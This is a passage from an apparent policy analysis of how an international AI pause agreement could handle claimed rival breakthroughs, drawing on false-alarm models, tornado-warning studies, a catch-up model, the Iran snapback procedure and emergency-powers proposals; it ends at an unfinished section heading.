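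*G*<sub>0</sub> − *qS* < *K* < *G*<sub>1</sub> − *rS*.

In the following example, the review detects half of false claims, wrongly judges a tenth of true claims to be false, and imposes a penalty of 40. The amounts are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

| Party | Gain without an emergency | Gain in a real emergency | Costs that work without review | Costs that work with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
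| Cautious member | 20 | 100 | 20 to 100 | 0 to 96 |
| Laggard | 60 | 80 | 60 to 80 | 40 to 76 |
| Leader | 60 | 50 | None | 40 to 46 |

A single cost works for all three parties only if there is a review, and it must be between 40 and 46. Negotiators would have to find this narrow range without knowing what release is worth to each party. A review no better than chance would not help, because it would penalise true and false claims equally often.

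### How separate rights add up

Even a low rate of false alarms can end an agreement quickly if every party can suspend it for everyone. Suppose each of *n* parties triggers the exception falsely at a rate of *f* a month. If they do so independently, false alarms arrive at a combined rate of *nf* a month, and the chance that the agreement survives for *L* months without one is

e<sup>−*nfL*</sup>.

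If each of five parties raises false alarms at a rate of 1% a month, the agreement has about a 17% chance of lasting three years. There is an even chance that a false alarm will end it within 14 months.

| Number of parties | Chance of surviving 36 months at 1% a month each | At 0.1% a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 96% |
| 2 | 49% | 93% |
| 5 | 17% | 84% |
| 33, as in Finke's scenario | Less than 0.001% | 30% |

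For an agreement among five parties to have a 90% chance of lasting three years, each party could raise a false alarm no more than about once in 142 years. This rate is how often a party would raise a false alarm of its own accord, whereas the error rate in the five-member voting example applied each time an alarm came to a vote.

The formula overstates the danger if the parties react to the same rumours. If all five always raised a false alarm together, they would be no more dangerous than one, and the agreement would have a 70% chance of surviving. The formula understates the danger if one party's suspicions make the others more suspicious. It also treats any false alarm as the permanent end of the agreement. If a declaration frees only the party that makes it, or soon expires, the agreement may survive several false alarms, and the formula gives only the chance that none occurs.

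The more a party loses by making a declaration, the less often it will make a false one. Suppose a party's temptation to make a false claim varies from month to month and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10, so that large temptations are much rarer than small ones. The chance that it exceeds a loss of *K* in a given month is then e<sup>−*K*/10</sup>. A loss of 46 gives a monthly rate of 1% per party, and a loss of 69 gives 0.1%. For five parties, increasing the loss by half in this way would raise the agreement's chance of surviving three years from 17% to 84%. The improvement would be smaller if very large temptations were more common than this distribution implies, as they might be when a company thinks it is close to superintelligence.

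### Whether people stop believing the warnings

A false alarm may also lead people to ignore a true one later. Tornado warnings provide some evidence, because forecasters issue many of them and researchers can see what happens next. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). In a regression that held other factors constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4%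 to 11%.

The study did not observe whether people ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, examined behaviour more directly by interviewing 804 people by telephone soon after 17 weather events in the United States. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. In the main model, an increase of ten percentage points in the false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking such action. But only 11% of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

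It is unclear how false alarms might have changed people's behaviour. Nearly two-thirds of those interviewed thought there were few or no false alarms in their area, although in most areas more than half of the alarms were false. Their estimates did not track the actual share of false alarms or predict whether they took shelter.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action, and residents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also mostly found that false alarms did little harm. The evidence therefore suggests that a cry-wolf effect is possible, but not that it is certain or always large.

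A weather forecaster also gains nothing from a false warning. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, about 41% of people described a false alarm as an event that had not happened as predicted, and 35% as a warning given without good reason. A few thought someone had lied to them. How people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they took shelter, but governments may care more about motive. They would probably forgive a partner that misread a satellite picture more readily than one that used a false alarm to get ahead.

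### Limiting false claims without silencing true ones

A fine for declaring an emergency may not deter false alarms, because release from the agreement could be worth more to a leading developer than any fine it would agree to in advance. The agreement could instead require a party that declares an emergency to admit inspectors to its own data centres, which the party would especially want to avoid if it had been cheating. The party could also lose the right to make another declaration for some time. Similarly, under world trade rules, a country that has used a safeguard to protect an industry must normally wait at least two years before using one again for the same product.

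Publishing the evidence would help in a different way, by letting others check the claim. Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that nobody can. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If a government could publish verifiable evidence and chose not to, others would have reason to doubt that it had any. But it might be protecting a source. In the 1950s the United States could not have published its best evidence on Soviet missiles without revealing its secret U-2 spy flights.

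A party could at least show the other members where its analysts disagree. The American estimates recorded dissents in footnotes, and in August 1960 the forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 launchers to 700. Because the estimates were secret, voters heard mainly the alarming conclusions.

Proportionate release, which raises the limit only as far as the rival's advance requires, reduces the gain from a false alarm. But it gives the accuser a reason to exaggerate how far ahead the rival is, the problem Crawford and Sobel describe. A choice between two fixed levels of release might work better than a sliding scale. In the example above, with a bias of 0.1, the others could learn only whether the advance was large or small, so a finer scale would add little.

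The main objection to making declarations costly is that the cost also discourages honest parties, which can rarely be certain that an emergency is real. In an example with the three parties from the earlier table, a declaration costs 43. Each party knows only the probability that an emergency is real, and compares its expected gain from release with the cost and the expected penalty. The cautious member would declare only if the probability exceeded 45%. If missing an emergency would be much worse than raising a false alarm, the parties might want it to declare at 10%.

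The laggard would declare an emergency once it put the probability of a breakthrough at just over 8%, because it gains almost as much from release when there is no emergency as when there is one. The cost of declaring would stop it from lying when it knew the probability was zero. But weak evidence might be enough for its officials to persuade themselves that the probability was 9%. Costs and penalties can therefore deter deliberate lies, but they leave much of the problem of officials interpreting evidence in the way that suits them.

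Forecasters have faced a milder form of this pressure. After 2012 the US National Weather Service put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Lim and colleagues note that false alarms became less common, but forecasters also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and gave shorter notice. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning and had not become more skilful. He still saw merit in reducing false alarms, because people might take the remaining warnings more seriously. His study with Sutter found that the harm from more false alarms roughly cancelled the benefit of earlier warning, so neither change was an easy way to save lives. The WHO may similarly have delayed its Ebola declaration because it had been criticised over H1N1.

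A refundable deposit would discourage honest parties less than a fixed cost does. In the same example, each party could put down 130 and lose it only if the review condemned its claim. A party that knew its claim was false would expect to lose 65, which is more than any of the three could gain. The cautious member would now declare when it saw a 34% chance of a breakthrough, instead of 45%. The reviewers could lower that threshold further by returning the deposit whenever the evidence had justified the alarm at the time, even if no breakthrough had occurred. They would need to see the original intelligence, and a careful liar might still pass off a false claim as an honest mistake. The deposit would hardly affect the laggard, which would still declare at 7%. Preventing that would require better evidence about the rival or a decision-maker with less to gain.

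## Delay, deadlock and what happens when no decision is reached

Most safeguards against false alarms take time. Inspectors have to travel, experts meet and notice periods run, and a rival that has made a real breakthrough keeps working in the meantime. The parties may also never agree, in which case the default outcome takes effect.

### From a secret advance to an answer

Five stages separate a rival's secret advance from the moment when another party is back at work.

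| Stage | What has to happen | Comparable times |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the project | A few months for Japan's oversized battleships in 1937–38 |
| Proof | The accuser gathers evidence that others will accept | Six years for the Krasnoyarsk radar, from its discovery to the Soviet admission |
| Deliberation | The holder of the decision right decides | The WHO took between one week and nearly 20 weeks, the longest for Ebola |
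| Notice | The party seeking release waits | 90 days in the 1936 naval treaty, four months in Finke's proposal, 12 months in MIRI's draft |
| Restart | The party gathers its staff and chips and resumes training | No AI agreement has yet tested this |

Suppose detection takes three months, proof one, deliberation one, notice four and the restart one. The party then resumes work ten months after its rival began to cheat, which is soon enough only if the rival needs more than ten months to catch up.

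Some stages can overlap. A party could prepare its restart while the notice period runs, which would save a month here. But a laboratory assembling chips and data for a large training run looks much like one about to cheat, so the agreement would have to specify which preparations it allows.

### Gan's agreement clock

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models how long a rival would need to catch up and how that time changes during a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research.

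A follower that cheats makes progress in two ways. In the simplest version of the model, its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and learning from the leader closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap. If the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the follower draws level after

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

A follower six months behind would catch up in six months if it kept pace entirely through its own research, but one that relies partly on learning from the leader would take longer, because it has less left to learn as the gap closes. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and infers that about 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader.

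The 12 months apply only at the start of the pause. Both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same gap to close but does research faster, so it catches up in 8.6 months.

The next step is to ask whether both governments would still want the agreement. Gan gives each possible outcome a value, the same for both countries:

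- 2.5 if both hold back
- 3.2 for a country that cheats and gets away with it
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances

If monitors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. The response window, *w*, is the catch-up time minus the time the other country needs to restart. Monitoring costs money, and its intensity *m* is the average number of findings a month that it would produce about a country that was cheating. The chance that a cheat escapes notice for the whole window is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so cheating does not pay if

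e<sup>−*mw*</sup> (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which gives *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring and will not spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (racing is worth 1.0) |
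|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

If the leader can restart at once, cooperation lasts until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If it needs one month to restart, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens cooperation by about four months because the catch-up time shrinks by roughly a quarter of a month for every month of the pause. Gan applies this delay only to the restart, but time spent on proof, deliberation and notice would have the same effect, since it also comes between the finding and the response.

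The notice periods in the draft AI agreements would leave little or no time for the other steps. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months and the window must be at least 6.89 months, so all the steps after detection can take no more than about five months. If a four-month notice period like Finke's applied to a restart, interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that cooperation would last only about four months, even if proof, deliberation and the restart itself were instant. A 12-month period like that of Scher and colleagues would rule out cooperation from the start. But neither draft was written for this case. Finke was considering an outsider's data centre, and Scher and colleagues want the year to be used to disarm a departing state, not to release it.

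### What the dates depend on

Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and both strongly affect the result. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and a four-month notice period would bring that forward to about month 17. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never cooperate. A commitment to equal safety research, which makes cooperating safer and cheating less tempting, moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

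How soon a follower catches up also depends on its computing power. A follower six months behind in capability, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not sustain an agreement at the basic monitoring cost. China would gain computing power under Plan A, so the plan itself could shorten the time before China catches up.

In this model, monitoring can also be enough to deter cheating but still be unlikely to catch it in time. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat within the window, and would take about 31 months on average to produce a finding. A government that would accept at most a 10% chance of a successful secret advance would need six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

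Gan assumes that every finding is public and true, in which case nobody would need time for proof or deliberation. Real parties need time for both because some alarms are false, and on Gan's figures they would lose four months of agreement by spending a month on checking. The paper does not estimate how many false alarms a month of checking would prevent, so it cannot show whether the checking is worth that loss.

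The time available for a decision also depends on what counts as losing. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it, even temporarily. But in the main example, a leader that did nothing until the pause ended on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower's secret advance would not be decisive, and the leader would have time for a slower procedure. This will not reassure governments that expect a lead at earlier milestones to bring military power.

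The threat to restart is also credible only if restarting is better than waiting. When Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race during the first six months of the pause. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

These dates come from one author's working paper and are no basis for setting the length of a treaty. Gan's finding that the response window shrinks over time is more reliable, provided that computing power keeps growing during the pause. In every variation that began with a response window, the window had shrunk two years later.

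### Chips that pile up during a pause

Forethought makes a related argument about Plan A but focuses more on what follows a breakdown. The plan would pause software progress around 2030 while the stock of computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the plan, so one that would have lasted a year might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and might take as little as a day.

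No committee or inspection could work at that speed. Forethought warns that taking days to detect a violation or deliberate about it could be fatal. Algorithms add to the danger from chips. Under the plan, companies would publish new algorithms and the governments would then ban those they considered too risky, so a cheat could adopt all the banned techniques at once. Over the 2030s, more countries and companies would acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion of their own, and one of them might go first for fear that another project was about to.

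How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would be without a pause. Forethought reasons that if an ordinary race were 99% likely to end in human extinction, making it faster could hardly make it worse. But if the risk of extinction without a pause were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the chips accumulated during a failed pause could make it much more dangerous than no pause.

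In Gan's model, ten times the computing power makes research only about three times as fast. Forethought's figures give a steeper speed-up, so the response window would shrink more quickly. Both arguments support limiting the number of chips as well as their use. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling, and the parties would have as long to decide in the third year as in the first.

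Forethought leans towards freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly, arguing that governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The main drawback would be reduced safety, because more computing power lets developers build large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of smaller ones that are harder to follow. Better software, unlike data centres, could also leak to secret projects. As a middle course, Scher and colleagues' draft bans research into better AI chips but allows monitored production to continue, which would slow the build-up without ending it.

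### How the Iran deal reversed a vote

Even with plenty of time, the parties may not agree. Under MIRI's draft, a proposal that lacks consensus fails and the existing limits stay. Under the snapback procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, deadlock restored the UN sanctions.

Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The other parties were the UN Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) and Germany. They wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. The procedure avoided this, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains:

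1. A participant that believed another was guilty of "significant non-performance" could take the matter to the deal's Joint Commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
3. If no Council member had proposed a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote.
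4. The resolution needed nine of the 15 votes and no veto.
5. If the Council did not adopt it by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically.

A veto could therefore restore the sanctions but not block their return. The United States, Britain and France could each start the process and then veto any resolution to continue the relief, so in practice each had a self-judging clause that took effect after a delay. Germany could start the process but had no veto, so it needed either a permanent member to veto the relief or at least seven members to withhold their support for it.

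The two stages together take up to 65 days. An AI agreement that copied them could use that much of its response window, about as long as the longest restart delay Gan considers.

### The clock that nobody would start

The United States left the deal in May 2018. On 20 August 2020 its secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, notified the Council that Iran was in breach and claimed to have started the 30-day period. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), the United States argued that the Council's resolution named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to start the procedure. It said that leaving the deal had ended only a non-binding political arrangement.

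Opponents argued that a country could not stop participating in an agreement and keep the powers of a participant. A legal memorandum published by Just Security (2020) called the American attempt unlawful on those grounds. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote to its president to reject the American claim, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). The Dominican Republic and the United States did not.

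Indonesia held the presidency that month, and its ambassador, Dian Triansyah Djani, said he could take no further action without consensus. The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020) reports that Niger, which took over in September, stood by that decision. Later that month the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but most governments ignored this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

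The procedure was automatic once it had begun, but it named nobody to decide whether it had begun. The Council's president in effect made that decision by declining to act, supported by the other members' letters. An AI agreement with an automatic default would have the same weakness if a party could dispute who may start the clock or whether a notification is valid. The agreement could name an official to answer those questions within a day or two.

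### The European snapback

France, Germany and Britain started the procedure on 28 August 2025. They told the Council that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit. They said several hundred kilograms of it were enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and were unaccounted for. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency after Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites.

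The three governments had offered to extend the existing arrangement if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The 30-day limit led to some progress. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume inspections, but it contained no deadlines, and the Europeans could not have verified Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended.

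South Korea, which held the presidency, put the resolution to a vote on 19 September. Four members (Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan) voted to continue the relief, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, 2025). Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also failed by four votes to nine on 26 September (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*). The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time the next day (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025).

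Holding the vote on relief, rather than on imposing sanctions, decided the outcome. Nine states voted against relief, the minimum needed to pass an ordinary resolution, but Russia and China could have vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions.

Iran and Russia disputed the Europeans' standing too. Iran's foreign minister argued that they had forfeited their rights by breaking their own commitments, including their promises of economic benefits. Russia objected that they had not completed the Joint Commission stage. According to a record published by the UN Security Council (2025), the Europeans replied that they had activated it in January 2020, although they had suspended it soon afterwards. But this time the president put the resolution to a vote, and most members accepted the result. Russia, China and Iran still refused to recognise the sanctions, so the procedure restored them in law but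 did not ensure that everyone would apply them.

Security Council Report notes that the Europeans also wanted to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council presidency. They could not have used the procedure after 18 October, when the Council was due to close the Iranian file. The holder of a right has more reason to use it when it is about to expire, and a breakthrough exception with a fixed end date could likewise encourage a declaration.

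The Council also had better evidence than it would have in most AI cases. Inspectors had measured Iran's enriched uranium for years before losing access, and the 2025 dispute was mostly about who was to blame and who had the right to complain. The deal's reversed vote has never been tested on an accusation that might be factually false.

### Inspections that go ahead unless the council objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a reversed vote for a more modest purpose. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

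No state is known to have requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, so there is no record of how the rule works in practice. Governments may have been reluctant to accuse one another openly or to invite an inspection in return. A default that favours action has no effect unless a state first makes a request.

Scher and colleagues borrowed challenge inspections but not the rule that they go ahead by default. Their draft also requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors, though the technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which might prevent a dispute over names. It limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would discourage harassment even if inspections went ahead by default.

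### Which default suits an AI agreement

In an agreement between only the United States and China, the default when the two disagreed would largely determine who decides. If the limits stayed in place unless both countries agreed to suspend them, the country suspected of a breakthrough could veto the suspension. If the limits lapsed after 30 days unless both agreed to keep them, the accuser could release itself by voting no, so the rule would amount to a self-judging clause with a month's notice.

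With more members, a default applies when they are too divided to decide. The five independent voters in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 alarms are real. A decision either way needs four votes, so the group deadlocks when two or three members vote for release.

| If there is no decision | Real emergencies that lead to release (of 50) | False alarms that lead to release (of 950) |
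|---|---|---|
| The limits stay | 37 | 6 |
| The limits lapse | 50 | 250 |

Letting the limits lapse would catch about 13 more real emergencies but also cause about 243 more false alarms. It would be the better default only if a missed emergency were more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In this example, the members are as likely to split when the emergency is real as when it isn't, so a deadlock leaves the probability that it is real at 5%, the same as before the vote.

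The example favours keeping the limits, but a mistake either way could be permanent. Developers cannot unlearn what they discover after a wrongful restart, and the cautious parties may never catch up if they hold back when they should have restarted.

It is also unclear how much harm a wrongful restart would do. In Gan's model, two countries racing at full speed face an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a two-year mutual pause reduces it to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it gets there too, the chance is 99% without the pause and 79% with it. A party that accepts the second assumption will worry less about ending a pause by mistake, though it still has much to lose.

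The parties could choose what happens by default when no decision is reached, based on how much damage a mistaken step would do. A mistaken inspection exposes some secrets and wastes some time, so an AI agreement could let inspections proceed unless most members objected, as the chemical weapons treaty does. The limits could be lifted entirely only if enough members voted for it. A small, temporary increase in the training limit falls between the two, and could lapse unless the members renewed it, like the 30-day emergency changes in MIRI's draft. Any knowledge gained from the extra training would remain.

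The default for release could also depend on whether the suspect allowed an inspection. If guilty governments refuse inspectors four times as often as innocent ones, as in the earlier example, a refusal raises the probability of a real emergency from 5% to about 17%. Letting the limits lapse would then be the better default if a missed emergency were about five times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 19 times as bad. A suspect could no longer keep the limits in place just by refusing access and waiting. But an innocent government with military secrets in its data centres would have to choose between exposing them and freeing its rival from the limits.

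## Dividing the decision among several actors

A slow procedure does less harm if a threatened party can act before it finishes. An agreement could let that party respond to a suspected breakthrough immediately, with others deciding later whether the response may continue. It could also require more support for a longer or larger release from its restrictions, or set a measurable trigger in advance.

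### Acting first and answering for it later

Article 51 of the UN Charter divides the decision on how to respond to an armed attack between the attacked state and the Security Council. The state may defend itself without asking permission, but only until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. It must immediately report what it does to the Council, which keeps its full authority to intervene, as Just Security explains. But the article sets the Council no deadline, so the state can continue defending itself if the Council does nothing.

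In the UN's early years, some states asked for a Security Council meeting to report acts of self-defence, but letters soon became the usual method, according to the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council. The site's *Reporting to the Security Council Pursuant to Article 51* (2020) records that on 8 January 2020 the United States and Iran each reported that they had acted in self-defence. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran had fired missiles at an American base in Iraq. Nobody has to answer such letters, and the Council did not rule on either claim.

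Article 51 does not specify what a report must contain, and other states find the letters hard to locate, according to a meeting summary circulated by the United Nations (2021). Most states at that meeting thought silence should not count as accepting a claim. Mexico (2025) blamed the silence largely on the Council's opaque handling of reports. *The Article 51 reporting requirement for self-defense actions*, which draws on reports from 1998 to 2013, questions whether reporting has much value. *The Reporting Requeriment to the Security Council* is more hopeful and proposes minimum contents for a report, including an explanation of how the action meets the conditions for self-defence.

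The Council can still pass judgement when its permanent members agree. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons there. This argument was close to a claim about a rival's breakthrough. The Council unanimously condemned the attack 12 days later, but it imposed no sanctions and could not restore the reactor.

Trade law adds time limits. A safeguard is a temporary barrier that protects an industry from a surge of imports. Under the 1947 trade rules, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, a government could impose one before consulting anyone if delay would cause damage that would be hard to repair. It then had to consult immediately. If the talks failed, it could keep the barrier, but the governments it had harmed could withdraw trade concessions.

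The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* keeps the test of damage that is hard to repair. Piérola-Castro (2022) notes in *Article 6, Provisional Measures* that the government must also make a preliminary determination. The agreement requires this to rest on clear evidence that increased imports have caused or threaten to cause serious injury to the industry. According to a summary by Occidental College, the government may then raise tariffs for up to 200 days while its own authorities complete a full investigation. If they find no serious injury, it must refund the money. A developer could not give back what it had learned from a training run, and 200 days is nearly the whole American lead over China, so a provisional release in AI would need a much shorter limit.

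Outside review of safeguards comes later and takes longer. In the early 2000s UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted six panel reports on safeguards since 1995, all of which went to appeal. President Bush imposed full safeguards on steel in March 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them and the European Union threatened retaliation. The review changed American policy, but by then the steel industry had received more than half of its planned three years of protection.

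### Ackerman's escalator

A provisional release can also become permanent if nobody ends it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) addresses this problem in a proposal for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. It draws on the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator but not himself, and the dictator had to leave office after six months. Rome appointed about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none overstayed. Ackerman thought it impractical to replace a modern leader in a crisis, so he relied on a voting rule he called a "supermajoritarian escalator".

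| Approval needed | How long the emergency may then last |
|---|---|
| The executive alone | One week if the legislature is sitting, two at most if it is not |
| Simple majority | Two or three months |
| 60% | Two months |
| 70% | Two months |
| 80% | Two months at a time |

The emergency would end if a vote to extend it failed. Ackerman argued that frequent votes would stop people from treating emergency powers as normal, and that a president who expected to need the opposition's votes would use the powers more cautiously. Legislators could support the emergency at first and oppose it later without looking weak. Once an extension required 80% support, a vote of 79 to 21 in favor would not be enough to continue the emergency. Opposition parties would also have special access to information about how the government was using its powers.

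In the United States, an emergency that continues by default can be hard to end. The law requires Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, but Congress ignored this requirement for more than 40 years, according to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*. A president can renew an emergency by signing an order, and Congress in practice needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto and end one. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, proposes that emergencies lapse after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend them. But regular votes may not be enough. France declared a 12-day state of emergency in 2015 and kept renewing it until 2017, according to an article from Temple University.

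In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) doubted that Ackerman's escalator of repeated votes and rising thresholds would have a calming effect. It might push legislators towards extremes, and several false alarms could teach the public to ignore declarations. They also objected that emergencies could last hundreds of days. If a six-month emergency followed an attack every five years, the country would spend a tenth of its time in one. Their most relevant objection for AI is that Ackerman's powers require an actual attack, so the government could not use them against a danger that only its intelligence agencies could see, which is largely the kind of danger a breakthrough exception exists for.

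Vermeule (2006) argued in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy, because the motives and political opportunities he ascribes to politicians are incompatible with it. Rival AI developers might have the same problem. If they distrust each other enough to need an escalator, those likely to benefit from a long release may refuse to accept the escalator.

The escalator also has fewer distinct steps in a small coalition. With five members, a simple majority and 60% both require three votes, while 70% and 80% both require four. Suppose each member judges the evidence afresh at every vote and is right 80% of the time. The first vote would end 94% of unjustified releases, but a justified release would have only a 48% chance of surviving all four votes. If the members repeated their first votes, that chance would be 74%.

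The main risk of later votes is therefore that they will end releases that should continue, unless new evidence improves the members' judgement. Ackerman could assume that the need for emergency powers usually fades after an attack. But a rival that has really broken through may get further ahead each month, so the case for release could grow stronger while the rule made the release harder to maintain.

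### Bigger responses, heavier rules

Ackerman's percentages limit how long an emergency lasts, but not what the government may do during it. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, argued that detention without suspicion, the main power Ackerman had in mind, is immoral in itself. An AI agreement would similarly need to limit what a release permits, and it could require more support for more dangerous steps. Raising the training limit in stages, as Finke envisages for an agreement winding down, would suit this design.

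The table gives an invented example. Its last column applies the earlier threshold, *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is now the harm of taking the step needlessly and *M* is the harm of wrongly holding back.

| Step | What a party may do | Who could authorise it | *F* compared with *M* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Assemble staff, data and chips, but not train above the limit | The party itself, after telling the others | One-ninth | 10% |
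| Matching | Train up to the level the rival has reached | An independent body | Equal | 50% |
| Full suspension | Train without a limit | Four-fifths of the members | Four times | 80% |

If early reports put the probability at 30%, the party could prepare but not train. If an inspection raised it to 60%, the party could match its rival. Preparation would also shorten the restart, and in Gan's model each month cut from the restart prolongs cooperation by about four months.

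A small step can provoke a larger one. When Russia mobilised its army in July 1914, Germany demanded that it stop and then declared war. A rival that saw a laboratory assembling chips might start assembling its own, and each government could describe its own preparations as a response. Inspectors could reduce the danger by confirming that no training had begun.

Choosing the steps in advance has another drawback, which Tribe and Gudridge identified in Ackerman's plan. Powers listed in a law beforehand may not fit the crisis, but legislators who wait until after an attack choose them in a panic. Steps based on training limits would be of little use if the rival's breakthrough came from a better way to run existing models.

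### Triggers that the parties set in advance

The parties could replace some of this judgement with numerical thresholds. An AI agreement might raise the limit when any developer trained a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, or put a certain number of advanced chips in one place. *Clarity Before Crisis* (Menon, 2026) recommends something similar for financial regulators. Congress would define beforehand the factual triggers for their emergency powers. The regulators would have a limited set of tools and would have to be open about their actions from the start.

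Such a trigger saves time because the parties settle the hardest question, how much rival progress is too much, before they know whom the answer will favour. In an emergency, someone only has to check a number, which could take days instead of months if the number is public. However, a trigger would not reveal a secret data centre.

A rival could avoid the trigger by stopping training just below it, for example at 0.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, then renaming the model and continuing in a second run of the same size. The agreement could count all the computing power behind a model, but developers would then look for another gap in the definition. Finke expects that companies with money at stake will try to meet a condition whatever its purpose, while anyone who prefers the limits will try to prevent it from being met.

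One condition that Finke considers is an absence of harmful AI incidents, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could keep it from being met by causing an incident. A database lists 370 incidents for 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors, so one more deliberate incident would not stand out. Developers can exploit even a calendar date, because those who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race.

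Triggers also go out of date. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a rival could use an eighth of the original computing power to build a model as capable as the one the negotiators feared, and never reach the trigger. Finke thinks limits on capability itself, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, could eventually avoid this, but nobody has yet specified them in a way that resists manipulation. A technical body could revise the trigger every year, but it would then hold an important part of the decision right, because a small change in the number could release everyone from the agreement.

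The risk is lower if a trigger authorises only preparation or a short provisional release, and someone must judge the evidence before the release goes further.

### Five rules tested on three invented cases

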